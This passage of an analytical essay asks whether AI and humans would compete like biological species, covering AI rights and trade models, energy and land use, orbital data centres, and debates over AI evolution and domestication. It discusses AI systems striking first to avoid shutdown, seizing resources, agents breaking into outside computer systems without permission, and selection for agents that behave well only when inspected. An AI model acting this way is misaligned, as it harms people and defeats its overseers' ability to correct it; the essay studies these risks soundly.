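AI systems can already talk to people, so the communication barrier would hardly apply, but the value barrier might. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, whereas ants can do things that people can't. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while after AI becomes powerful and points out that even an unskilled creature can be useful by moving out of the way.

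Her example also leaves out most of the temptation to steal. Killing a colony of ants yields some dirt and a few mouthfuls of food, and loses the work the ants could have done cleaning pipes. But people own farmland, power stations and mines, which would still be useful to someone who got rid of the owners.

### Worth more as raw material

A common objection in discussions of AI is that a sufficiently advanced AI could turn an inefficient worker and their resources into a more efficient machine, instead of trading with the worker or ignoring them. Trade would then be the AI's best option only if it gained more from trading than from converting the worker, so a positive gain from trade would not be enough.

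The threat to human bodies, taken literally, is the least convincing part of this argument. An adult's fat and protein hold roughly 200 kilowatt-hours of energy, which is worth perhaps $20 as electricity and is less than the energy in three months of that person's food. The land and power that support a person for decades are worth far more.

A more capable AI has more to gain both from trading with people and from converting the resources they use to its own purposes. If it becomes ten times as productive with an hour of computing, it gains ten times as much from each hour of computing that a human worker saves it. But it may also find much better uses for an acre of land. Conversion becomes more attractive relative to trade if the AI is short of land or energy that people use, and less so if it is short of computing that they don't use. Conversion takes factories and time, so an AI that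 can't build machines quickly may prefer to trade for now.

### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to change the payoffs by law. They consider AI systems that can plan, have goals people don't share, and are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping human control. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI would have a reason to strike first.

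They model this as a game with invented payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Promising to leave it running wouldn't help either, because humans would lose by keeping the promise and the AI would know it. A contract not to fight would also fail, because the loser of a war couldn't sue the winner.

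But courts can enforce small contracts. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each such deal is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

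They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but if trade is too likely to end, no number of deals is enough. If each deal has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the expected total is at most 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. For it to exceed 5,000, the chance has to be below 0.06 percent. Two sides that trade every day can therefore tolerate about a 20 percent risk each year that trade will end, but if they trade once a year, the risk has to be less than 0.06 percent.

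The prize for attacking also stays at 5,000 however long the parties trade. In reality, trade would create more wealth to seize, and an attacker could keep its earlier profits. It would lose only the gains from future trade, so an AI that expected human work to become worthless next year would have little reason to delay an attack.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. The next table uses Salib and Goldstein's payoffs to calculate how likely a side must think an attack is before attacking becomes its better choice.

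| Deals each side expects | Value of trade | Attacking first pays if the chance of being attacked is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than war, which would put the two sides near the bottom of the table. They also recommend granting AIs rights early, while humans could still dominate them, because giving up that advantage would show that humans meant to cooperate.

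Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but in neither case could one side replace everything the other offered.

### Who would enforce the rights

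A court can make a buyer pay a seller, but it can't punish someone who has defeated the state. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win a war with almost no losses. They think law matters mainly for the wide range of AIs less powerful than that. Within that range, judges, police and soldiers would mostly follow the law, so changing the law would change what humans did and what an AI could expect from them.

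Their own bargaining example shows that the terms of peace depend on power, and that a stable peace can still leave the weaker side very little. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. But suppose an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent. The AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting, so it would accept peace only if humans kept less than about 2 percent.

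Humans could improve their position by making war more damaging for an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest systems that would shut down some copies of a dangerous AI, or cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose. Destroying chip factories would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt most people. Even an unreliable system might deter an attack, though an AI could try to disable it first, and an accident could set it off.

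Like Smith's, their case for long-run trade assumes that the AI is short of computing capacity. If it were short of energy instead, they write, it would have an incentive to seize power production and "let humans starve in the dark."

### Whether rights would speed the transfer

An AI that can own property can buy computing, weapons and political influence. It might trade peacefully only until it was strong enough that it no longer needed to. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict would come anyway without rights, so in the worst case rights only delay it. They admit that a delayed war could be worse, because humans might have had some chance of winning an earlier one.

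This reply depends on the assumption that war is the default. If developers could have kept an AI under control without granting it property, giving it the means to grow stronger would add a danger instead of postponing one.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs couldn't improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. An AI that owned property would have an added reason to obey, because it could be fined.

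Those rules might still allow it to buy farmland. If people sold 5 percent of their remaining land each year, they would have half left after about fourteen years and a tenth after 45. Every seller might be satisfied with the price, but people who owned no land would get nothing from the sales and would have to pay more for food. Salib and Goldstein recognise that trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources have been sold, after which people need to offer work worth buying.

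### Owners with nothing to sell

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that people could keep their property even if their work became worthless. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He points out that Alaska couldn't stop the other 49 American states from seizing its wealth, about a trillion dollars. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because a seizure would make everyone else fear being next and stop investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

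His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized factories and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In an interview he said industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. The country was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures did not cause all of the decline.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) was not convinced that AIs would see themselves in the position of the other 49 states. Filan suggested that AIs could take property only from those who produced nothing, which would leave every productive AI safe. Assadi answered that today's productive AIs will be obsolete once better ones arrive, and will then want to keep their savings.

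A society can also protect property for some people and not for others. The United States took land from Native Americans for generations while settlers' own titles remained fairly secure. Assadi replies that breaking treaties with the Cherokee made other tribes less willing to negotiate and prolonged expensive wars. That shows the seizures had drawbacks, but not that they left the settlers worse off overall.

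He accepts that his argument would fail if one AI quickly became more powerful than everyone else, because that AI would have no other AIs to fear. He puts the chance of a rapid, software-driven takeoff at 5 to 10 percent. He thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful society of AIs meets human society suddenly, and compares this to the British colonisation of Tasmania. If AIs join the economy gradually, he expects them to come to depend on its laws, much as both Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach do.

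An AI that could upgrade itself whenever a better model appeared would have less reason to worry about becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thinks an AI may be much easier to upgrade than a person, because engineers can record what it learned from and inspect all of its artificial neurons.

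## Which resources humans and AI would compete for

Competitive exclusion requires a resource that limits both sides, so the table lists what people and AI both use and how scarce each resource is now.

| Resource | Why people need it | Can supply grow? | What AI's owners could use instead | Scarce now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Heating, industry, keeping food | Yes, over years | Nothing, though better chips need less | In some regions |
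| Land | Food and homes | Hardly | Orbit | Near good grid connections |
| Water | Drinking and crops | Locally, at a price | Air cooling | In dry regions |
| Minerals | Wiring, tools, fertiliser | Yes, from poorer ores | Recycled or different metals | A few |
| Chips | Phones and computers | Yes, over years | Nothing | Yes |
| Room for waste heat | A tolerable climate | No | Orbit | Not globally |
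| Attention | Care, company, customers | Only with population | Selling to other machines | Always |
| Investment | Housing, hospitals, power lines | Yes, with the economy | AI's own profits | Increasingly |

### How many doublings away

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), this was 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and data centres built for AI used only about a third of that share. The rest powered email, video and online banking.

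Other estimates range from 447 to 788 terawatt-hours. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) attributes the lower figure to the consultancy Gartner. The higher figure, from S&P Global, includes cryptocurrency mining. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power at once. By the IEA's figures, AI-focused data centres drew about 18 gigawatts on average.

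Everyone alive together needs about 0.8 terawatts of food energy, by Yudkowsky's figure. The world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, or roughly 20 terawatts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, calculated from a figure in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). The next table shows how long data centres would take to match each of these, starting from 55 gigawatts.

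| Benchmark | Average power | Doublings | Years at 15% growth | Years if demand doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy of everyone alive | 0.8 TW | 3.9 | 19 | 4 |
| World electricity in 2025 | 3.6 TW | 6.0 | 30 | 6 |
| World energy supply in 2025 | 20 TW | 8.5 | 42 | 9 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 21.6 | 107 | 22 |

Growth of 15 percent a year is close to the IEA's projection, in which data centres use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Annual doubling is closer to the recent pace of the leading AI companies. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. If that trend continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, whereas the IEA projects that AI-focused data centres worldwide will use an average of only 53 gigawatts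 in 2030. Part of the gap comes from comparing peak demand with average use, but the two forecasts still disagree.

Nachtrieb and Smith estimate about 60 years to the sunlight limit, instead of 107, because they apply 15 percent growth to all the energy the world uses. This assumes that energy use by factories and cars would immediately start growing as fast as AI's. They also count all data-centre electricity as AI's. One of them works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that might gain if computing moved into space. They do list several things that could slow growth, though, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data.

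Other users would notice long before AI used most of the world's electricity. They start to lose out once data centres need more additional electricity each year than the world adds. If total supply grows by g percent a year and data-centre demand by a percent, that happens when

data centres' share of electricity > g / a.

World electricity demand grew by 3 percent in 2025. If that continued and data centres' demand grew by 15 percent a year, they would take up all the growth once they used 3/15, or 20 percent, of all electricity. They would reach that threshold in about 2049. Demand from AI-focused data centres alone grew by 50 percent in 2025. At that rate, they would reach their threshold of 6 percent in about 2032. The IEA expects much slower growth, with their consumption tripling between 2025 and 2030. Data centres of all kinds took about 70 of the roughly 930 terawatt-hours that the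 world added in 2025.

Supply could also grow faster than 3 percent. Solar power grew by about 30 percent in 2025. Ostrovsky expects the United States to build enough power stations, because a company that can pay for AI chips can usually pay for the electricity to run them. But AI's owners can therefore outbid most other customers while electricity is short, which raises the cost of living for people who depend on wages.

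### Shortages that are already visible

Data centres cluster together, so they already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data.

Analysts disagree about how data centres affect electricity bills. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity cost 76 percent more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor who attributed up to a quarter of that rise, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's forecasts. Prices rose much less in Texas, which has also attracted many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa often rose more slowly than the national average.

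These findings can all be true. A data centre built where the grid has spare capacity helps pay for existing power lines. If the grid is full, the utility has to build more, and other customers may have to share the cost.

Many American data centre developers can't get a grid connection quickly, so some are building gas-fired power stations on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre's demand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, so a town that wants one for its own power station may have to wait longer. Gas turbines can also pollute the air, which people need to be clean and computers don't. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply near an xAI data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

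Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water. Each litre carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so if data centres had shed all their heat this way in 2025, they would have evaporated about 0.7 cubic kilometres. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming. The estimate excludes the water that power stations and chip factories use, but even a total several times larger would be a small share of worldwide withdrawals. A dry county could still run short. A company can avoid evaporating water by cooling with air, although that usually takes more electricity.

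These are shortages of power lines, turbines and water in particular places. A new power line can end a local shortage, and a data centre can avoid one by being built elsewhere, but moving doesn't help with a global limit. A local shortage can still kill people who can't move or pay. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions and is thought to have been made worse by the use of farmland for cash crops. He also notes that agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short.

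### What holds AI back now

For now, AI's growth depends heavily on resources people could live without. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Smith's point about the rising cost of chip factories is based on Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of building one doubles every four years. Some minerals needed for advanced power electronics are scarce because governments have restricted trade in them.

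Money may become a constraint too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months. Some of that money could have paid for housing or power lines. But investors can stop lending if AI earns less than they hoped, which would slow AI's growth before it ran short of energy.

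The supply of human attention is almost fixed. People have about 130 billion waking hours a day in total, and children, friends and anyone selling a human service need some of those hours. AI companies also want them, because attention leads to sales. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. An AI that sold its work to other machines would need hardly any human attention, so a more independent AI would compete with people less for it.

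The resource that limits AI can change. If factories made far more chips, AI would probably run short of electricity or land next. The chip shortage incidentally protects people's supply of both by limiting how much AI can use.

### Bardi's treeline

Bardi thinks AI and people could divide the planet as trees and grass divide a mountain. Both need sunlight, and trees generally win by shading the grass. Above a certain elevation, cold interferes with the movement of nutrients between a tree's roots and leaves, so grass grows there without trees.

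Bardi expects AI to run mostly on solar power. Solar panels work best on flat, dry, sunny land where few people live, such as the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia. They do worse in cloudy tropical forests, in monsoon regions and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is bad for panels but is land where people could live reasonably well.

Solar power could run today's data centres on very little land. If a sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, and panels cover half of it and turn 20 percent of the light into electricity, the site yields 20 watts per square metre. At that rate, 55 gigawatts would need about 2,800 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Luxembourg. If demand grew by 15 percent a year, the solar farms would cover an area the size of the Sahara after 58 years, twice that area after 63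 years, and all the ice-free land outside Bardi's 30 to 40 percent after 74 years.

There is no obvious reason for the growth to stop there. Trees can't live above the treeline, but a solar panel still works in a cloudy country. Suppose a panel costs $50 a year and produces 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a desert or 500 in a rainforest. The desert panel pays for itself once electricity is worth 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the rainforest panel once it is worth 10. A higher price for electricity can therefore expand the area where panels are worth installing, much as a higher price for palm oil can shrink the apes' forest.

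Bardi accepts that AI could cover the worse land too, but argues that it would put its limited supply of solar panels in space, where they produce most. This holds while panels are scarce and good sites are plentiful, because a panel in a rainforest would produce more elsewhere. Once AI has filled the good sites, the rainforest is the best place left. So the treeline protects people only if there is always more room somewhere better, and Bardi's case depends mainly on whether AI can move into orbit.

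### Data centres in orbit

Above the atmosphere, a solar panel has no clouds to block the light and, in some orbits, no night. It can receive about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the average at a good site on the ground. SpaceX has applied to launch a million data-centre satellites and proposes to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

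*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares one gigawatt of computing in orbit with one gigawatt on the ground. Elon Musk has claimed that satellites could provide 100 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, the orbital system would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $2 billion to launch at the $200 per kilogram that van Berkel expects from SpaceX's Starship rocket. A ground data centre of the same power costs $35 to $60 billion to build, so launch would be a small part of the total.

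Both assumptions are optimistic. The Starlink satellites in van Berkel's comparison that come closest to Musk's ratio provide 50 kilowatts per tonne, so satellites with the same total power would weigh twice as much. Launching one gigawatt of them at $2,000 per kilogram instead of $200 would cost $40 billion. Designers may well reduce the weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes 16-megawatt satellites that combine chips, solar cells and radiators in the same panels, but nobody has built one.

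Besides the cost of launch, the satellites themselves have to be cheap enough to compete with the ground facilities they would replace. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts the power supply, cooling and buildings of a ground facility at $10 to $40 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips. A Google design study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), estimates that launching power capacity at $300 per kilogram would cost about $1,200 per kilowatt per year, or 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is about twice what van Berkel allows for a ground data centre's energy.

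Cooling looks manageable. A satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate of

P = AσT⁴,

where A is the radiating area, T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant. A 100-kilowatt satellite with a radiator at 370 K (97°C) needs 94 square metres of surface, or a 47-square-metre panel that radiates from both sides. If the radiator is at 330 K, it needs 58 percent more. Either is smaller than the 250 square metres of solar panels such a satellite carries. The calculation ignores the heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, so a real one would have to be larger.

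Training a large model in orbit is harder because thousands of machines have to exchange data constantly. By van Berkel's formulas, a ground network of 8,000 racks has at least 4,000 parallel links between its two halves, compared with about 89 for a flat grid of 8,000 satellites and 400 for a cube. The measure is crude because much of the traffic passes between neighbours, but it supports his conclusion that training in orbit is unlikely to be competitive. He thinks running finished models there may be feasible, but AI developers would still depend on ground sites for training.

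Expanding quickly would also be difficult. At van Berkel's figure of 50 Starship launches per gigawatt, adding 100 gigawatts a year would take 5,000 launches, or about 14 a day. SpaceX launched 12 to 16 of its smaller Falcon rockets a month in 2025.

Satellites in low orbit last about five years and then burn up, leaving aluminium oxide particles in the upper atmosphere. American government scientists simulated 10,000 tonnes of satellites re-entering each year and found temperature changes of 1.5 degrees high in the atmosphere. At Musk's figure for satellite weight per kilowatt, a fleet of only five gigawatts would result in 10,000 tonnes re-entering each year.

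When satellites burn up, their metal is also lost, whereas metal from a ground data centre could be recycled, so more has to be mined. Bardi suggests mining the Moon for silicon and aluminium, and asteroids for iron and nickel. Copper is rare everywhere, but geological processes on Earth have concentrated it in convenient deposits, so an AI that got all its sunlight in space might still compete with people for copper. Bardi expects future humans to live partly by recycling the ruins of today's cities, so they could be badly off even if they kept Earth as their own territory.

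Electricity generated in orbit could still protect people on the ground by limiting what AI's owners would pay for electricity on Earth. If the owners could always get more in orbit for 14 cents a kilowatt-hour, they would have no reason to pay much more than that on Earth for the same work. The limit would hold only if rocket and satellite factories kept up with demand, and many people in poor countries couldn't afford 14 cents anyway.

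### Waste heat

Suppose fusion made energy practically unlimited. Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, and Earth has to become warmer to radiate more of it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming as

ΔT / T₀ = [1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S)]^(1/4) − 1.

Here T₀ is the present average temperature, about 288 K, and Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. S is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of it that Earth reflects, about 0.3.

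Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts from greenhouse gases. To warm the planet by 6 degrees, heat from energy use would have to reach about 20 watts per square metre, some 500 times today's level. Balbi and Lingam use 6 degrees as a danger point because research suggests that a rapid rise of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse. If all energy use grew by 2 percent a year, waste heat would cause that much warming in a little over 300 years, or in about 45 years if growth were 15 percent. The formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would probably add to the warming.

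Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power or fuel because the sunlight would have arrived anyway. It still adds some, because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose desert ground reflects 30 percent of sunlight, while a panel reflects 10 percent and turns 20 percent into electricity. The panel then adds one watt of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with 2.5 watts from a nuclear or fuel-burning plant that is 40 percent efficient. Dark forest reflects less light than desert, so panels there would add less heat. The bright deserts where Bardi expects AI to settle are among the places where panels would add the most heat.

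Computing in orbit would avoid most of the problem if the satellites sent down data rather than power. On the ground, machines could tolerate the warming better than people could. Van Berkel quotes a claim by Musk that AI chips can run at 370 K, whereas a rise of 12 degrees in the average temperature could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for humans and other mammals. Chips would be more expensive to cool in hotter air but could keep running, giving machines the kind of advantage that *Paramecium aurelia* had in Gause's tubes.

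## Whether AI is a separate population or part of human society

In Gause's tubes, each species of *Paramecium* reproduced without help from the other and would have done better alone. AI systems still rely on people to build them, pay for their electricity and decide which versions to keep. The competition equations describe two populations that can each grow without the other, so they may not fit AI at all.

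### Four tests for a separate population

Four tests can help decide whether AI is a separate population. They combine ideas from several authors, none of whom uses all four.

| Test | AI systems in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do they copy themselves, with variations that later copies inherit? | New versions inherit features from old ones, but people direct nearly all the copying | Partly met |
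| Do they control their own reproduction? | Developers and users decide which systems to train, release and delete | Unmet |
| Do they hold resources of their own? | Some can spend money and computing time, but people and companies own both | Unmet in law, partly met in practice |
| Do they act on aims that differ from their makers'? | Some break their developers' rules, apparently to complete an assigned task | Partly met |

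The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three, since developers usually adapt or imitate existing systems instead of starting again. But systems can meet these conditions without copying themselves. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes today's large language models as systems that persist and improve through retraining "without independent reproduction".

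*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, says biologists commonly judge whether an animal is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Commercial AI systems have less control over their reproduction than cats, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. Much simpler programs in a simulation called Tierra do control their reproduction. They copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody chooses which ones survive, but they can't leave the simulation.

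An AI agent with access to a bank account can spend money without asking anyone, though its owner can normally cancel the access. Property rights of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose would change this by letting the agent own the money itself.

In incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' computer systems without their developers' permission. This is evidence that AI can act against its makers' wishes, but not that it has lasting aims of its own. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes an animal's drives, which include self-preservation and persist across situations, from a program's goals, which are narrow and depend on the task. The distinction is useful, but an agent with only a temporary goal can still do damage while pursuing it.

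### Competition between firms and states

If Hendrycks is right, competition could produce AI that passes all four tests even if nobody intends it. He imagines a careful company telling its agent to pursue a goal without ever breaking the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will usually do better, so other companies copy it. Companies that check every decision also lose business to those that check less, and armies face similar pressure from their rivals. Once AI systems develop new AI systems, people have less influence over each generation, and a generation might last only minutes.

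Suppose one agent in a hundred follows the looser rule, and such agents multiply 5 percent faster than the others each time companies replace their agents. They would make up half of all agents after about 94 replacements, which would take nearly eight years if companies replaced their agents monthly, or less than two if weekly.

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts. By this definition a mechanical loom could be selfish too, since looms spread and displaced hand weavers. But looms don't resist being switched off, so AI's success in replacing workers is weak evidence that it will try to preserve itself.

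### Breeding AI like dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then a narrower one to predict selfishness.

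This is a fair criticism of the general argument, but the example of the two companies doesn't depend on blind selection. A buyer could knowingly choose the agent that bends the rules because it makes more money.

Inspection could reverse the result. If inspectors find and withdraw 10 percent of the rule-breaking agents before each replacement, their numbers shrink by 5.5 percent relative to the others, because 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. Withdrawing about 5 percent would cancel their advantage. So the disagreement depends partly on how often someone catches bad behaviour and whether they act on it.

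Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers partly on their safety records, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But airline passengers care about crashes because they are at risk themselves. A company whose AI harms strangers might not lose any customers, so regulators or courts would have to make the harm expensive for it.

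They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear power because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

Boudry and Friederich's main concession is that AI could become selfish and very dangerous if it went feral, like a domestic animal that escapes and breeds without human control. This could happen if AI systems copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems might still plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That should not reassure people much, because such systems could still compete with them.

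### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think some current techniques are moving towards ecosystem scenarios. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding because people chose the tests.

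Müller and his co-authors object that farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't make the animals harder to control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can write software and use the internet.

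They also object that many different people copy and modify openly released models, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry compares these people to medieval farmers, who bred crops without any central plan. He argues that breeders with different preferences make it less likely that all AI will end up selfish. This may be true of AI as a whole, but a single careless breeder could release a system that copies itself.

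Their best argument is that imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the earlier example, suppose inspectors catch 10 percent of ordinary rule-breakers but only 1 percent of rule-breakers that behave well during inspections. The ordinary rule-breakers become rarer, while the others gain about 4 percent at each replacement. An agent could begin behaving well under inspection by accident, without a hidden plan, and developers would keep it because it passed.

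Models are scoring better on alignment tests, which measure whether they behave as people want, and Boudry sees this as a sign that domestication works. But scores would also improve if developers were selecting for systems that behave well only when tested. We would need evidence from ordinary use to tell which is happening.

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published a commentary by Boudry with a reply from the three authors. They wrote that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its behaviour because they won't understand its inner workings. Boudry answered that breeders had always judged dogs this way. Unlike a dog, however, a sufficiently capable AI might study how people select it.

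The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or by design. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI helps track down feral AI. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

That comparison is reassuring only while AI needs a host. A program hiding on rented servers depends on people to keep them running, but one that controlled its own power stations and chip factories would not. Boudry notes in a footnote that humans are an exception among predators because they drove several large animals to extinction. He says those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI.

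### AI as a tool, a partner or an organ

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described large language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that lets people use what others have learned. A library can make one town richer than another without being a competing species itself. On this view, people with AI compete against people without it. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, similarly describes competition between cultures turning into faster competition between combinations of cultures and AI.

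Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that life has often become more complex when separate organisms joined into larger wholes, a process called symbiogenesis. He sees AI as part of that history rather than as a rival to humanity.

Rainey and Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI could form a single evolutionary individual. People might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. Dependence alone wouldn't make them one individual, because the combination itself would have to reproduce, vary and pass on its features, so that selection could favour some combinations over others.

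Rainey later described three ways the relationship could develop:

- AI never reproduces, but it influences which people have children and how well they do.
- AI systems form their own lines of descent and become partners of human families or groups.
- Parents pass AI systems on to their children, for example because a society gives each child a system derived from the ones its parents used.

Only the second and third could make humans and AI reproduce as a unit. The second starts with AI as a separate population, so humans and AI could compete for a long time before their interests matched.

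Companies might combine with AI sooner than families do. Companies compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that a company could put its knowledge, routines and training methods into an AI system and copy that system to a new site with new staff. Competition would then favour companies whose systems copied well, and perhaps staff who followed the systems' instructions.

Rainey bases his warning about such combinations on mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but they have lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls them. He thinks humans could end up in a similar position, even though they created AI. Mitochondria are in no danger of extinction, so competitive exclusion would be the wrong model for that future, but people might still have little influence over it.

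### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which AI stays inside companies and governments and never forms a separate population. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. Voters and customers can make demands openly, and workers, taxpayers and soldiers also have influence because institutions can't function without them. In the United States, labour's share of economic output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output.

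If AI replaced most workers, companies would lose a reason to look after their staff, and many of their customers would lose their main source of income. Companies could then sell to whoever still had money, including other companies.

Kulveit and colleagues give rentier states as an example of governments that need their citizens less, because they live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on citizens' work. Their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI profits might behave similarly, and automated police and soldiers would not refuse its orders as people sometimes do. But Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Institutions built before AI takes over most work might last in the same way.

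Using one institution to correct another can also create new problems. For example, paying people an income from taxes on AI would make them less exposed to the market but more dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

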